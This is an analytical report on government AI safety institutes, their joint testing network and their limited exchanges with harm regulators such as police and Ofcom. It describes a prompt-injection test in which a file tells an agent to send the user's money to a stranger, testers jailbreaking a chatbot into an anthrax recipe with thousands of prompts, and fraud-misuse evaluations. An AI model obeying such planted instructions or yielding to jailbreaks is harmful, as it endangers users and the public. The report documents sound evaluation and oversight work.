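In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three were technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. Britain's 2023 summit strongly influenced all three. An entry in the OECD's policy database, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), describes the British institute as the model for several later ones.

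Araujo and colleagues treated the EU's AI Office as a separate case because it is also a regulator. Singapore and Canada seemed as if they might join the first wave, but little information about their institutes was public yet. They thought France might begin a second wave with more emphasis on innovation and the benefits of AI. This could appeal to developing countries such as India, where much of the discussion was about health, education and agriculture.

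The classification describes what institutes did in 2024 but provides little information about their origins in an industrial taskforce, a measurement laboratory and an IT agency.

It fits the present less well. France combined safety with industrial promotion, as Araujo and colleagues had expected, but the United States, a founding member of the first wave, began doing the same in 2025. Singapore, whose status was uncertain in 2024, has since become one of the two most active leaders of joint testing.

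### A network for measurement

The institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India is not a member.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects changing priorities and the need for the science to keep pace with AI, and presents public trust as a way to get more people to use the technology. The old name must have been awkward after Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from their own institutes' names earlier that year.

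Its members have published three joint tests. In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models on three existing benchmarks. Singapore and Japan co-led the language tests the following February, while Britain led a cybersecurity strand.

In the July 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues call "common risks" in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). Britain again led on cybersecurity. Each institute worked on risks it already knew, so the exercise gave Singapore little practice in leading work on more dangerous risks.

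In Singapore's part, an agent might receive an order to commit fraud, or an innocent task with a malicious instruction hidden in it. For example, a user asks the agent to read a file, and the file contains a command to send the user's money to a stranger. To pass, the agent must complete the task and ignore the command, so refusing the task also counts as a failure. The testers wrote imitation tools so that no agent could move real money.

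### Whose methods spread

Singapore's methods spread during these exercises, because most participants worked with results from its Moonshot toolkit and followed its instructions for marking answers. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) classified every member's published role in all three exercises and found that the countries that led each exercise also ran the main tests and built the tools for analysing them.

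Kenya is the clearest example of the imbalance. For the 2025 test of agents, its institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran them, and scored them with its own instruments. The automated judges disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the languages of countries with little or no control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues don't claim that the division of work caused these errors, but Kiswahili speakers were well placed to notice them and had little power to change the tool. (The reports may also leave out some work by participants, so a missing role doesn't prove that a country had none.)

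Other members also contributed to the methods. After discussion, the institutes added a "not applicable" label for answers that nobody could fairly mark as safe or unsafe. France tried different instructions for the automated judge, and South Korea varied the size of the models. Singapore later worked separately with South Korea on data leaks, with Japan on translating safety tests and with Canada on the consistency of automated judges. These projects are better evidence of Singapore's lasting influence than a single joint exercise, but they don't show that its partners use its methods when they work alone.

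The network's first written guidance draws more on the work of NIST, the American measurement laboratory. Members completed NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for a meeting in Seoul in July. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as building on existing guidance, above all a NIST document. The network's guidance advises evaluators to define what they want to learn, keep test conditions comparable, try to bring out a model's full ability, and record each run. Most of this advice applies to testing a model on tax fraud as well as on nerve agents.

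Tests are harder to share when their subject is dangerous. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute's paper for the network's series on good practice, argues for as much openness about methods as possible. But it would let evaluators withhold sensitive details, such as test questions on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, because publishing them could help an attacker or spoil the test. Published exercises are therefore more likely to spread tests for fraud than tests for catastrophic risk.

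## What an institute's origin implies about transfer of capacity

Britain, the United States, the European Union and Singapore each found a different home for the testing of frontier models.

| Marker | United Kingdom | United States | European Union | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Industrial policy, then frontier risk | Frontier models, plus some everyday harms until 2025 | A product-safety law with added rules for general-purpose models | Testing of advanced AI, added to research on privacy and trust |
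| Host organisation | The science ministry, now the Cabinet Office | A measurement laboratory | A Commission department that promotes technology and regulates platforms | A university centre, under an agency that promotes and regulates technology |
| First staff | AI companies, universities and safety nonprofits | The laboratory, the White House, universities and a testing nonprofit | Officials from AI policy and research funding; outside safety specialists | Mainly the research centre and the agency |
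| Methods | Evaluations, developed with outside testers | The laboratory's statistics and consultations; outside tests for dangerous capabilities | Document requests, inspections and evaluations | The agency's testing tools, extended to chatbots and agents |
| Powers | None | None | Evaluations, recalls and fines | None of its own |

Harm regulation appears mostly in the European column, and mainly as law. The row for first staff weighs most against the idea that practice carries over. No public evidence shows that an investigator or inspector from a harm regulator did early work at any of the four institutes. Skill usually has to come with people, so an institute's staff are better evidence of whether skill carried over than its powers are.

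### The argument that little carried over

A sceptic could argue from this history in four steps:

1. Harm regulators had practice with AI before 2023.
2. If that practice had produced capacity useful against catastrophic risk, governments would have drawn on it for their institutes.
3. Governments built new bodies instead and staffed them from outside.
4. So the practice had produced little of that capacity.

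Even if everyday AI cases teach regulators a great deal, regulators had handled few of them when Britain's taskforce was hiring in the summer of 2023. Italy's order against ChatGPT was a few months old, and the American employment agency was just reaching its first settlement over automated hiring. British regulators did not get their £10 million for AI skills until the following year.

The claim that governments built new bodies fits Britain best. The United States used a laboratory founded in 1901, Singapore a research centre and Japan an IT agency. On balance this supports the sceptic, because governments were often willing to reuse an old organisation, but when they did, they usually passed over the enforcement agencies.

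The weakest step is the assumption that governments would have used the regulators' skills if those skills had been useful. Governments had several other reasons not to use them.

Speed was one reason ministers didn't house the institute in a regulator. The Frontier AI Taskforce called itself "a start-up inside government" and published its first report eight weeks before the summit. Araujo and colleagues think the early institutes benefited from being small and free of the procedures that governments need for jobs like distributing welfare, where fairness matters most. But the need for speed doesn't explain why ministers borrowed no staff from a regulator, since the taskforce found time to arrange secondments from a nonprofit.

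Pay was another. Staff below the senior leaders at the British institute can earn up to £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names fixed pay scales and slow hiring as obstacles to bringing such people into government, and an ordinary regulator might have struggled even more. But investigators would presumably have been cheaper than researchers from DeepMind, and ministers still sought the researchers.

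Access to secrets also mattered. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that only governments could run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Britain's intelligence agencies have that knowledge, unlike its equality regulator.

Access to the models was probably the most important reason. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got them to promise early access. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training and that anyone would need to copy it. The companies refused, and the officials decided it was better to stay on good terms with them than to risk losing access altogether. Such talks would have been more awkward for a regulator with the power to fine those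 companies.

The pattern recurred in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The British institute, which cannot fine anyone, got to test it. The European Commission was about four months away from being able to fine Anthropic under the AI Act. *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, in The New York Times, reported that the Commission had met with the company at least three times but had not received access. An EU official said the two sides hadn't agreed on how to share the model, so fear of enforcement may not have been why the Commission lacked access.

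The desire for political credit is the hardest motive to document. A prime minister can unveil an institute at a summit more easily than fifty extra posts at a data-protection office. Ministers rarely say they are seeking credit, so the lack of evidence is little reason to rule this motive out.

Research on agencies with several tasks gives another reason to keep the work separate. The legal scholar Eric Biber found that agencies systematically do worse on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones, according to Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008). Preventing pandemics is harder to measure than resolving employment complaints, for example, because nobody can count the pandemics that didn't happen. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that, across a broad set of American federal agencies, those with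 more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the people or companies they dealt with. A regulator would be in that position if it were suing OpenAI over privacy while asking for a confidential look at the company's next model.

*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to show that one agency with competing missions can outperform two separate ones if the underlying work needs coordination. In 2023, work on hiring software and work on frontier models needed little coordination, so a minister who thought highly of the regulators could still have had good reason to leave them out.

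These other motives weaken the sceptic's inference, as an example with made-up numbers illustrates. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that regulators had useful capacity. They also think a government would put its institute outside the regulators 90% of the time if the regulators had nothing to offer, and 70% of the time even if they had plenty. By Bayes' rule, learning that a government did so should lower their initial estimate only to about 44%.

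The absence of investigators among the first staff is stronger evidence that regulating everyday harms hadn't built useful capacity, because governments can borrow a few people quickly and cheaply. If that absence was 95% likely without useful capacity and 50% likely with it, an initial 50% probability that the capacity existed falls to about 34%. The four governments aren't four independent tests, though, because some were following Britain's example.

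A conclusion that was correct for 2023 could be out of date by now. After Anthropic announced Mythos, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest American banks to discuss the risk of cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) notes that in recent years regulators had required banks to hold capital against such attacks, along with more mundane risks like lawsuits and rogue employees.

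The next month, Britain's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury went into more detail in their *Joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience*. They told financial firms to fix software flaws faster and in larger numbers, manage the risks from their suppliers' software, and be able to recover quickly from an attack. Existing rules already covered all of this, and the statement was not meant to add new expectations.

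The FCA, which regulates financial firms, already had rules and relationships with banks that helped it make them defend themselves when a new danger arrived. This looks like transfer, because the FCA is a harm regulator and a major cyberattack is a catastrophic risk. But specialists still had to find out what Mythos could do, and the FCA hadn't needed any practice with AI to build those rules and relationships.

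### The argument that something carried over

The American and European cases support an argument of much the same shape:

1. NIST and the European Commission had worked on ordinary harms before they took on frontier models. NIST had measured bias in face recognition, and the Commission had regulated online platforms and drafted a law on AI products.
2. Their governments then gave them the frontier work.
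3. Governments would not have done so unless the earlier work had built useful capacity.
4. So practice with ordinary harms built capacity for catastrophic risk.

This argument reaches the opposite conclusion from the sceptic's but has the same flaw, since both infer what an organisation had learned from whether a government chose it. President Biden could instruct the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, but not the independent regulators. That was reason enough to choose NIST, regardless of what it knew about bias. Anyone who discounts the sceptic's argument because governments had other motives has to discount this one too.

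The American case has a further weakness, since NIST does not regulate harms and was skilled at measurement before it studied bias. It could be good at assessing both bias and catastrophic risk without having learned the second from the first.

In Brussels, the AI Office and the officials who regulate platforms belong to the same department, but that doesn't prove that either has used anything the other learned. Proof would be something like an official spotting an evasive answer from an AI company because a video platform had once dodged a question the same way.

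The European case for transfer is stronger on powers, which are part of capacity. Lawmakers did transfer powers from product-safety law, but the knowledge of how to use them stayed with the product-safety inspectors.

Singapore's agency extended testing tools that it had developed for ordinary AI systems and that companies had used voluntarily. In both Singapore and the United States, the clearest candidates for transfer came from measuring ordinary faults in AI rather than punishing anyone for them. OpenAI's claim about institutions gaining experience may apply more to institutions that test AI than to those that enforce rules.

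### Product releases as an alarm

In her foreword to the British institute's founding paper, Michelle Donelan calls the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". If she was right, product releases helped by alarming governments, whether or not they taught regulators anything. The original Sputnik created the political will for NASA, which the United States opened within a year of the Soviet launch. But NASA was built largely from an aeronautics research agency that dated from 1915 and already employed most of the engineers.

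There is decent evidence that ChatGPT alarmed officials. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 local elected officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and about 500 in spring 2023. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%, though other events that year may have contributed. Across both surveys, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, so plenty of officials evidently wanted regulation without feeling able to decide on it themselves.

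Politicians did not react the same way everywhere. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén et al., 2024), a study of opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers, reports a preliminary finding that academics led the debate on AI while politicians stayed relatively quiet.

Sunak's alarm also came partly from the developers. TIME reports that he surprised the three chief executives by asking why they had signed a declaration that compared the risks of AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He later told The New York Times that the pace of development had surprised "even" them. ChatGPT may have been the reason they were invited to Downing Street, but their warnings could have mattered as much.

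Mythos is a useful comparison because it alarmed officials without a general release. The New York Times reported that the governor of the Bank of England warned that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber-risk world open", and that Canada's finance minister compared the threat to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. By 2026, a credible account of what a model could do was enough to alarm officials. Defenders of gradual release can reply that officials believed the account because they had spent three years using weaker models, which may well be true.

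*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) describes how the focus of the international summits moved from safety in 2023 to opportunity and faster innovation by February 2025. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman says he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework for advanced AI after he testified in 2023, but it never did.

The British institute has outlasted the alarm that led to its creation. Its mandate changed twice in 15 months, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), but it has kept its staff and funding under three prime ministers. Alarm can therefore have lasting effects if a government uses it to found an institution.

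This gives gradual release some support. In a March 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman said OpenAI released successive models partly so that the world would pay attention and think about governance before it had to rush. ChatGPT got attention, but Altman also said that "AI and surprise don't go together" and admitted that OpenAI was somehow "missing the mark" because people still experienced its releases as leaps. A Sputnik moment is the kind of shock he wanted to avoid. The British government also gave its institute the mission of minimising surprise.

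The institute's later work provides better support. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, and in April 2026 it published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Geoffrey Irving, who was its chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that good results also persuaded the rest of government to give it more freedom. This is close to what OpenAI hoped for in 2023, that an institution would learn from each system before the next one arrived. However, the people learning were specialists in frontier models, and some of their most valuable practice came from private access before release. Their progress is therefore little evidence of whether they would have learned the same things from hiring cases.

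Irving also describes a limit to learning from present dangers. His colleagues could test safeguards against biological misuse by trying to break defences that companies had already installed. But when they began to study how to contain a model that might work against its operators, no developer had such defences in place, so they had to simulate some to attack.

### From hiring software to pathogens

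Suppose six auditors at an employment regulator test hiring software for bias. They write 10,000 pairs of job applications, each pair identical except for the applicant's age, and compare how often the software passes older and younger candidates. A minister then asks them whether an unreleased model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen.

One way to find out is a human uplift study, the AI Security Institute's name for a test that resembles a randomised controlled trial. Ordinary users, such as novices, attempt a potentially harmful task with the model, and researchers measure whether it improved their performance. The auditors would understand this design at once, because they already change one thing, hold the rest constant and compare the results.

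The auditors would also notice that a small trial gives an imprecise result. Suppose 50 volunteers get the model, 50 get only a search engine, and everyone plans a laboratory procedure with a harmless microbe. Fifteen people succeed with the model and ten without it, or 30% against 20%. The 95% margin of error on that ten-point gap is about 17 points either way, so the model may have helped a great deal or not at all. With 10,000 invented job applications in each group, the margin on the same gap would be just over one point. Volunteers cost far more than invented applications, so the auditors would need a bigger budget or a finer measure, such as how many steps each person got right.

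| Skill | In the hiring audit | In the pathogen test | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test design | Change the age and compare | Give one group the model and compare | Yes |
| Sampling | Enough applications, typical of real ones | Enough volunteers, typical of likely attackers | Yes |
| Obtaining documents | Demand the company's records and look for gaps | Ask for the developer's own safety tests and look for gaps | The skill does, but the legal power may not |
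| Biology | Not needed | Judge which steps are hard and whether the advice would work | No |
| Classified knowledge | Not needed | Know which real threats matter most | No |
| Getting past refusals | Not needed, as the software ranks everyone | Make a reluctant model answer | No |
| Access before release | Rarely needed, as cases usually start with a complaint | Essential, and often dependent on the developer's consent | No |

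Biology is the biggest gap. The auditors can see whether the software rejected an older applicant, but they can't tell whether a page of advice on growing bacteria is correct. They might therefore be unable to distinguish a confident but wrong answer from a dangerous one.

Getting a chatbot to answer after it has refused is a separate skill. A New York Times reporter watched testers at the British institute ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. Hiring software doesn't refuse to rank applicants, so its auditors would have had no reason to learn how to get around a refusal.

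Classified knowledge is less of an obstacle than it sounds. The British testers agreed not to enter classified information into the companies' systems. Irving told TIME that they could ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that gives detailed advice about a harmless virus can also do so for a dangerous one. The auditors could run such a test once someone with the right background had chosen the virus.

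The auditors would be useful in a team with biologists and security researchers, but would not know enough to work alone. A government could get expertise in test design and sampling from any good statistics department. Unlike most academics, though, the auditors have experience of getting records from a company that would rather not hand them over, and of noticing what is missing. The British and American institutes relied on voluntary access and had little use for this experience in 2023. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) attributes the British institute's early access to the trust it had built with the companies, and demanding files might have damaged that trust. The first staff may therefore have lacked investigators more because the institutes lacked powers than because the regulators lacked skill.

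### What would settle the question

If that explanation is right, institutes should start hiring investigators once they gain the power to demand documents. The first place to look is the EU's AI Office, which has been able to enforce its rules on frontier developers since August 2026. If it recruits people from privacy and competition authorities and puts them on frontier cases, that will show that regulators' staff had useful skills all along. If it has used its powers for several years and still recruits its investigators only from AI companies and universities, the sceptic's argument will be much stronger, because reliance on voluntary access will no longer explain the failure to hire from regulators.

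A government could also run an experiment in which former investigators, AI researchers and mixed teams all review the same twenty safety reports from AI companies, half of them with an important test result or an awkward detail removed. If the mixed teams found more of the gaps than the researchers did alone, that would be direct evidence of transferable skill. The experiment would cost very little compared with an institute's annual budget.

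To judge the role of alarm, it would help to compare what governments build after a public release with what they build after a scare over a model like Mythos. If both lead to new posts and powers, governments don't need a public release before they act. If budgets rise after each scare and fall back within a year or two, alarm isn't building much capacity.

The strongest evidence would come from a narrowly averted disaster, because an inquiry could establish who first noticed the problem and where they had learned to look for it.

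## Staff, methods and information shared between institutes and harm regulators

Nobody has had to hold such an inquiry yet. But some safety institutes have worked alongside harm regulators for three years, long enough for each side to learn whether it needs anything from the other. Most of the documented exchanges are British. The institutes have mostly given help rather than received it, and the clearest help they got from those enforcing laws on everyday harms came from the police.

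### Fraud tests written with the police

In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) dropped bias from its remit and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. According to AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, the team works out where AI could help a criminal, tests whether current models do, and looks for remedies. It also planned to test consumer apps built on frontier models.

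The institute's most detailed public work on fraud is *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. For each crime, the researchers wrote sets of twelve requests, two for each of six stages: planning, researching the victim, creating a false identity, making contact, avoiding detection and scaling up. Some sets stated the criminal purpose openly, while others hid it, for example by presenting the requests as research for a security talk.

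In 20,088 evaluations, 88.5% of the answers were refusals or too generic to use, and 5.6% contained material that a fraudster could use straight away. That share was 22.5% for two models whose safety training had been deliberately undone. Hiding the purpose of a request raised the average score by 0.86 on a six-point scale.

These results are reassuring only about criminals who make little effort, because the testers tried only simple ways of getting round safeguards. They also tested only text, although much of the reported AI fraud involves fake images and video. They relied on experts to judge what a web search would turn up, and did not compare the models with people using a search engine. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so later ones may be more helpful to a fraudster.

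In a series of workshops, the police and officials who specialise in fraud checked the six stages against real cases, helped choose the three crimes, corrected requests that no real criminal would make, and helped write the marking scheme. They also scored sample answers, which the team used to choose an automated marker. The six stages draw on the Fraud Act 2006, under which a fraudster must dishonestly make a false representation, intending to make a gain or cause a loss.

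This is a documented case of a safety institute using the knowledge of police, who enforce the law against harms already occurring. The institute used their knowledge of fraud to study fraud, so the case doesn't show expertise in everyday harms transferring to work on catastrophic risk.

The test method came from the institute's frontier work. In late 2024 the institute published a way to evaluate AI models as scientific assistants with "long-form tasks", and Mai and colleagues later built long-form tasks about crime. They analysed the results with statistical software the institute had developed for evaluations in general. They were in the opposite position from the hiring auditors asked about pathogens, because they knew how to design a test but needed someone else to tell them what a realistic fraud looks like.

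The police probably had little AI expertise to offer. A 2025 report from Lancaster University and the Alan Turing Institute found that British law enforcement lacked the tools to tackle AI-enabled crime, and called for an AI crime taskforce inside the National Crime Agency (Lancaster University, *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*).

### Child abuse images and a law that blocked testing

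British law banned making or possessing child sexual abuse images in all circumstances. A developer who tested whether an image model would produce them could commit a crime if it did, so most companies relied on indirect checks.

In November 2025 ministers proposed letting the technology and home secretaries authorise particular developers and charities to run such tests. Reports of AI-generated abuse material to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, had risen from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, Home Office minister Hanson (2025) extended the proposed defence for testers to extreme pornography and to intimate images made without consent. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* reports that the bill became law in 2026.

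AISI says it helped to shape this legislation. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (December 2025), it also committed to working with the Home Office on the conditions for testing, including how to stop images leaking and how to protect the researchers who have to see them. On the same day, it published a safety protocol with Thorn, a child-protection organisation. The protocol sets out steps for developers and model-hosting platforms, and lists unsolved problems, such as reliably finding abuse material in training data.

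This may be the institute's largest practical effect on an everyday harm so far, because the new law lets other organisations do tests that used to be illegal. It is hard to tell from the institute's own account how much of this was its doing. There are no public figures yet on whether the law or the protocol has reduced the number of images. AISI expects offenders to keep misusing models they can download and run on their own computers, where a developer's checks before release offer limited protection.

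### What chatbots do to their users

The institute also studies people who use AI for innocent purposes. In December 2025 it published large experiments on AI persuasion in *Science*. It has studied whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, and how the wording of a question affects sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

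The institute surveyed more than 2,000 British adults and found that a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. It also looked at an online forum for AI companion users, which has more than two million members. Tech World BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* says that when the chatbots went down, users described "symptoms of withdrawal", such as anxiety, poor sleep and neglected responsibilities. People who join such a forum are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users, so their accounts are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

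Harm regulators had noticed the danger earlier. Italy's data protection authority used its legal powers against Replika in February 2023, partly because of the risk to emotionally vulnerable people. The authority had no large study to draw on. The British institute later had one, but it lacked the legal powers to act on the findings. No public evidence shows that either body used the other's work.

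Such research is a small part of the institute's output. The AI Security Institute published about 70 blog posts between its renaming in February 2025 and the end of October 2026. Four were about AI's influence on users, and three were mainly about criminal misuse such as fraud. Most of the rest dealt with cyberattacks, loss of control, safeguards or testing tools.

### An agreement with the government's purchasing agency

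The American center's main agreement on everyday uses of AI is a memorandum it signed in March 2026 with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and shared services for federal agencies. The GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try and adopt AI models. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the center will help develop guidelines for assessing a system before an agency uses it, and tools for measuring how well it then performs in employees' work.

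Suppose an agency wants a chatbot to help its staff answer questions about pensions. A general knowledge test won't show whether the chatbot confuses two pension schemes with similar names. The center's evaluators could show the agency how to build a test from its own past questions, and how to keep checking after the developer updates the model. This could spare pensioners wrong answers, even though no regulator is involved.

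But the GSA says the goal is faster and more secure adoption. It can recommend against a faulty product, but it doesn't investigate the product's maker or compensate anyone the product has harmed.

There is no public evidence of a similar agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). NIST's list of the center's announcements up to spring 2026 includes agreements with the GSA and with OpenMined, a nonprofit, but none with the FTC. There is also no public record of the FTC lending the center staff or sharing complaints with it, although the FTC had demanded records from OpenAI in 2023.

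### Ofcom's letter about Mythos

Ofcom, which regulates telecoms, broadcasting and online safety in Britain, has the best-documented working relationship with a safety institute. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, Ofcom worked with the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, to brief the companies it regulates.

On 21 April Ofcom's infrastructure director, Natalie Black, wrote to operators of essential services. In *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), she cited the institute's finding that Mythos was better at exploiting software flaws than any model it had tested before. She told the operators to assess the risk and act on it, in line with their existing security duties, and said Ofcom would contact them to check their progress.

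The institute knew what the model could do, the NCSC knew how to defend against it, and Ofcom had the legal authority to expect a response. Ofcom's part is a good candidate for transfer, for the same reason as the financial authorities' statement in May. That statement refers firms to the NCSC and doesn't mention the institute. In both cases regulators acted within their own sectors and did not help the institute test anything.

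In its strategy for 2026/27, Ofcom (2026) also reports "knowledge exchange" with the institute on shared interests, including AI safety, and says the two follow the development of technical standards together. It doesn't say what knowledge it contributed, but it would have some to offer. Staff at its laboratory for testing online safety technology have measured how easily someone can remove the watermarks that identify AI-generated images.

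### Few links with other regulators

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data-protection law, planned in May 2026 to write a code of practice on AI and guidance on AI agents. Its summary of those plans, ICO (2026), doesn't mention the institute. The ICO has a formal agreement to cooperate and share information with another government body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (ICO's *Memorandum of Understanding*). No equivalent agreement with the institute is public.

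The ICO and Ofcom also belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, along with the competition and financial regulators. The forum studied AI agents in 2025–26. The institute has done a lot of work on agents but is not a member of the forum.

In January 2026 ministers wrote to 19 regulators asking each for a plan to support safe AI innovation and yearly progress reports, according to the UK government's *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation?*. A regulator that spends its limited AI budget on helping businesses adopt the technology has less left for frontier risk.

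There is no public evidence that a national data protection or product-safety authority in continental Europe has lent staff to the EU AI Office's safety unit or passed complaints to it. The closest thing to joint work is probably the 2025 paper on AI's cyber risks that France's data protection authority signed with the four members of the French institute.

Complaints could be the most valuable thing the regulators have, because they show what has already gone wrong rather than what a model can do in an evaluation. But no regulator is publicly known to share its complaint files with a safety institute. Mai and colleagues based their fraud study on a public database of AI incidents and published figures from a bank, the police and a fraud-prevention body.

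Sharing the files might achieve less than it seems, though. Mai and colleagues point out that incident reports rarely specify which model a criminal used or how existing defences performed. Regulators and the police could ask about this on their forms, but most victims of a romance scam would not know what software wrote the messages. Developers would often know more, because they can search their own records.

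### Staff moves

The only named person who moved between a British regulator and the institute went from the institute to the regulator. Gabi Commatteo, a lawyer, helped write the government's 2023 white paper on regulating AI, and later worked on proposed rules for frontier AI and held a post at the institute. According to Imperial College London's *Fellows*, she is now head of AI regulation, policy and projects at the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, where her team is developing the rules for AI in medical devices. She took experience of frontier policy to a regulator of ordinary products, whereas if the optimistic argument is right, experience should move the other way.

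There is no public record of an investigator moving from a harm regulator to the institute, even on a short secondment. Some may have moved without publicity, because the institute had around 250 staff, including experienced civil servants, by the time it advertised for a deputy director under its old name (AISI's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*). The institute did agree in 2024 to swap experts with its American counterpart, and in May 2026 it signed an agreement with the Australian institute that could lead to staff exchanges.

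The most recent senior appointments followed the same pattern. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, who became director in August, had advised the government on AI and founded the start-up Look After My Bills. Nate Burnikell, who joined as chief strategy officer, had spent a decade in government departments.

In 2024 the institute also approached the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment to the civil service, about hiring technical specialists, because they were in such demand. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the arrangements that followed.

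Findings are easier to share than complaint files or staff, which probably explains some of this one-way flow. The institute publishes many of its findings, so a regulator can cite them without asking. Complaint files contain personal information, and a regulator that lends an investigator has one fewer for its own cases. Even so, there has been no publicly known secondment in three years, which suggests that neither side thought the investigators' skills were badly needed. Test results and methods have clearly moved from the institutes to people dealing with everyday harms. The police supplied knowledge in return, and Ofcom used its own powers when frontier risk reached its sector.

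### The proposal to test AI where people use it

Six months after the British safety institute opened, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) had called for a much closer partnership. It began with the weaknesses of testing models in isolation. A developer can train a model on the test questions or choose favourable tests. A small change to a product can also alter its behaviour and override its safety features, so testing one version may reveal little about the version the public gets.

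The third, more basic objection was that safety also depends on who uses a system and what for. Regulators can judge a cancer drug because they know who will take it and can weigh its benefits against its side effects, but a general-purpose model might end up in a search engine, a bank or a hospital. If a hospital uses one to summarise patients' notes, a laboratory test can measure how often the model leaves out an allergy. A medicines regulator would know to ask whether a tired doctor will notice the omission, which the test cannot measure.

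The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted the safety institute to work with sector regulators on ways to test particular products in particular settings, including products that don't use frontier models. It suggested starting with AI tools that the government was trying out. It also wanted the safety institute and the regulators to have legal powers over developers, and warned that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run.

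Defenders of the safety institute can reply that it is effective because it specialises. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute argued that a state evaluator can test with national security expertise that others lack. A month later it wrote that its tests were not "government safety certificates" but a basis for deciding whether to intervene. In saying so, it conceded part of the criticism, because a good result doesn't show that a product is safe.

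Specialisation makes particular sense for weapons. Someone trying to make a pathogen will use whichever model helps most, so it hardly matters whether the developer built it for hospitals or banks. The institute also has little more than 100 technical staff, too few to test every product. Its study of how people use AI agents examined 177,000 tools. Eric Biber's research on agencies with several goals suggests that a broader remit could pull staff away from rare catastrophes towards problems that are easier to count.

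The reply is weaker when a catastrophe could come from the way an organisation uses AI. Ofcom lists maintaining telecoms networks among the current and potential uses of AI agents. If an agent made a bad change to a network, people's ability to call an ambulance would depend on the backup systems and on how quickly engineers could reverse the change. A model tester is unlikely to know about either, but a telecoms regulator can find out. A sector regulator's ordinary knowledge could therefore be useful against a very large harm, and a joint test would be a good way to check whether it is.

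The safety institute has since moved some way towards the proposal. Its Societal Resilience team monitors how frontier systems behave in different settings, uses methods from the social sciences, and develops proposals for regulators as well as companies. In a pilot with the government's Future of Work Unit, the institute measured how much AI helps people with common workplace tasks. It also recruited Andrew Strait, one of the proposal's advocates. In 2024, when he was an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, he warned policymakers against relying on evaluations alone (ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*). He is now one of the safety institute's authors on the fraud study.

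However, the UK government has kept the institute's work separate from that of regulators. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) still describes the institute as testing models and regulators as dealing with how people use them. There is no public record of the institute and a sector regulator testing a product together.

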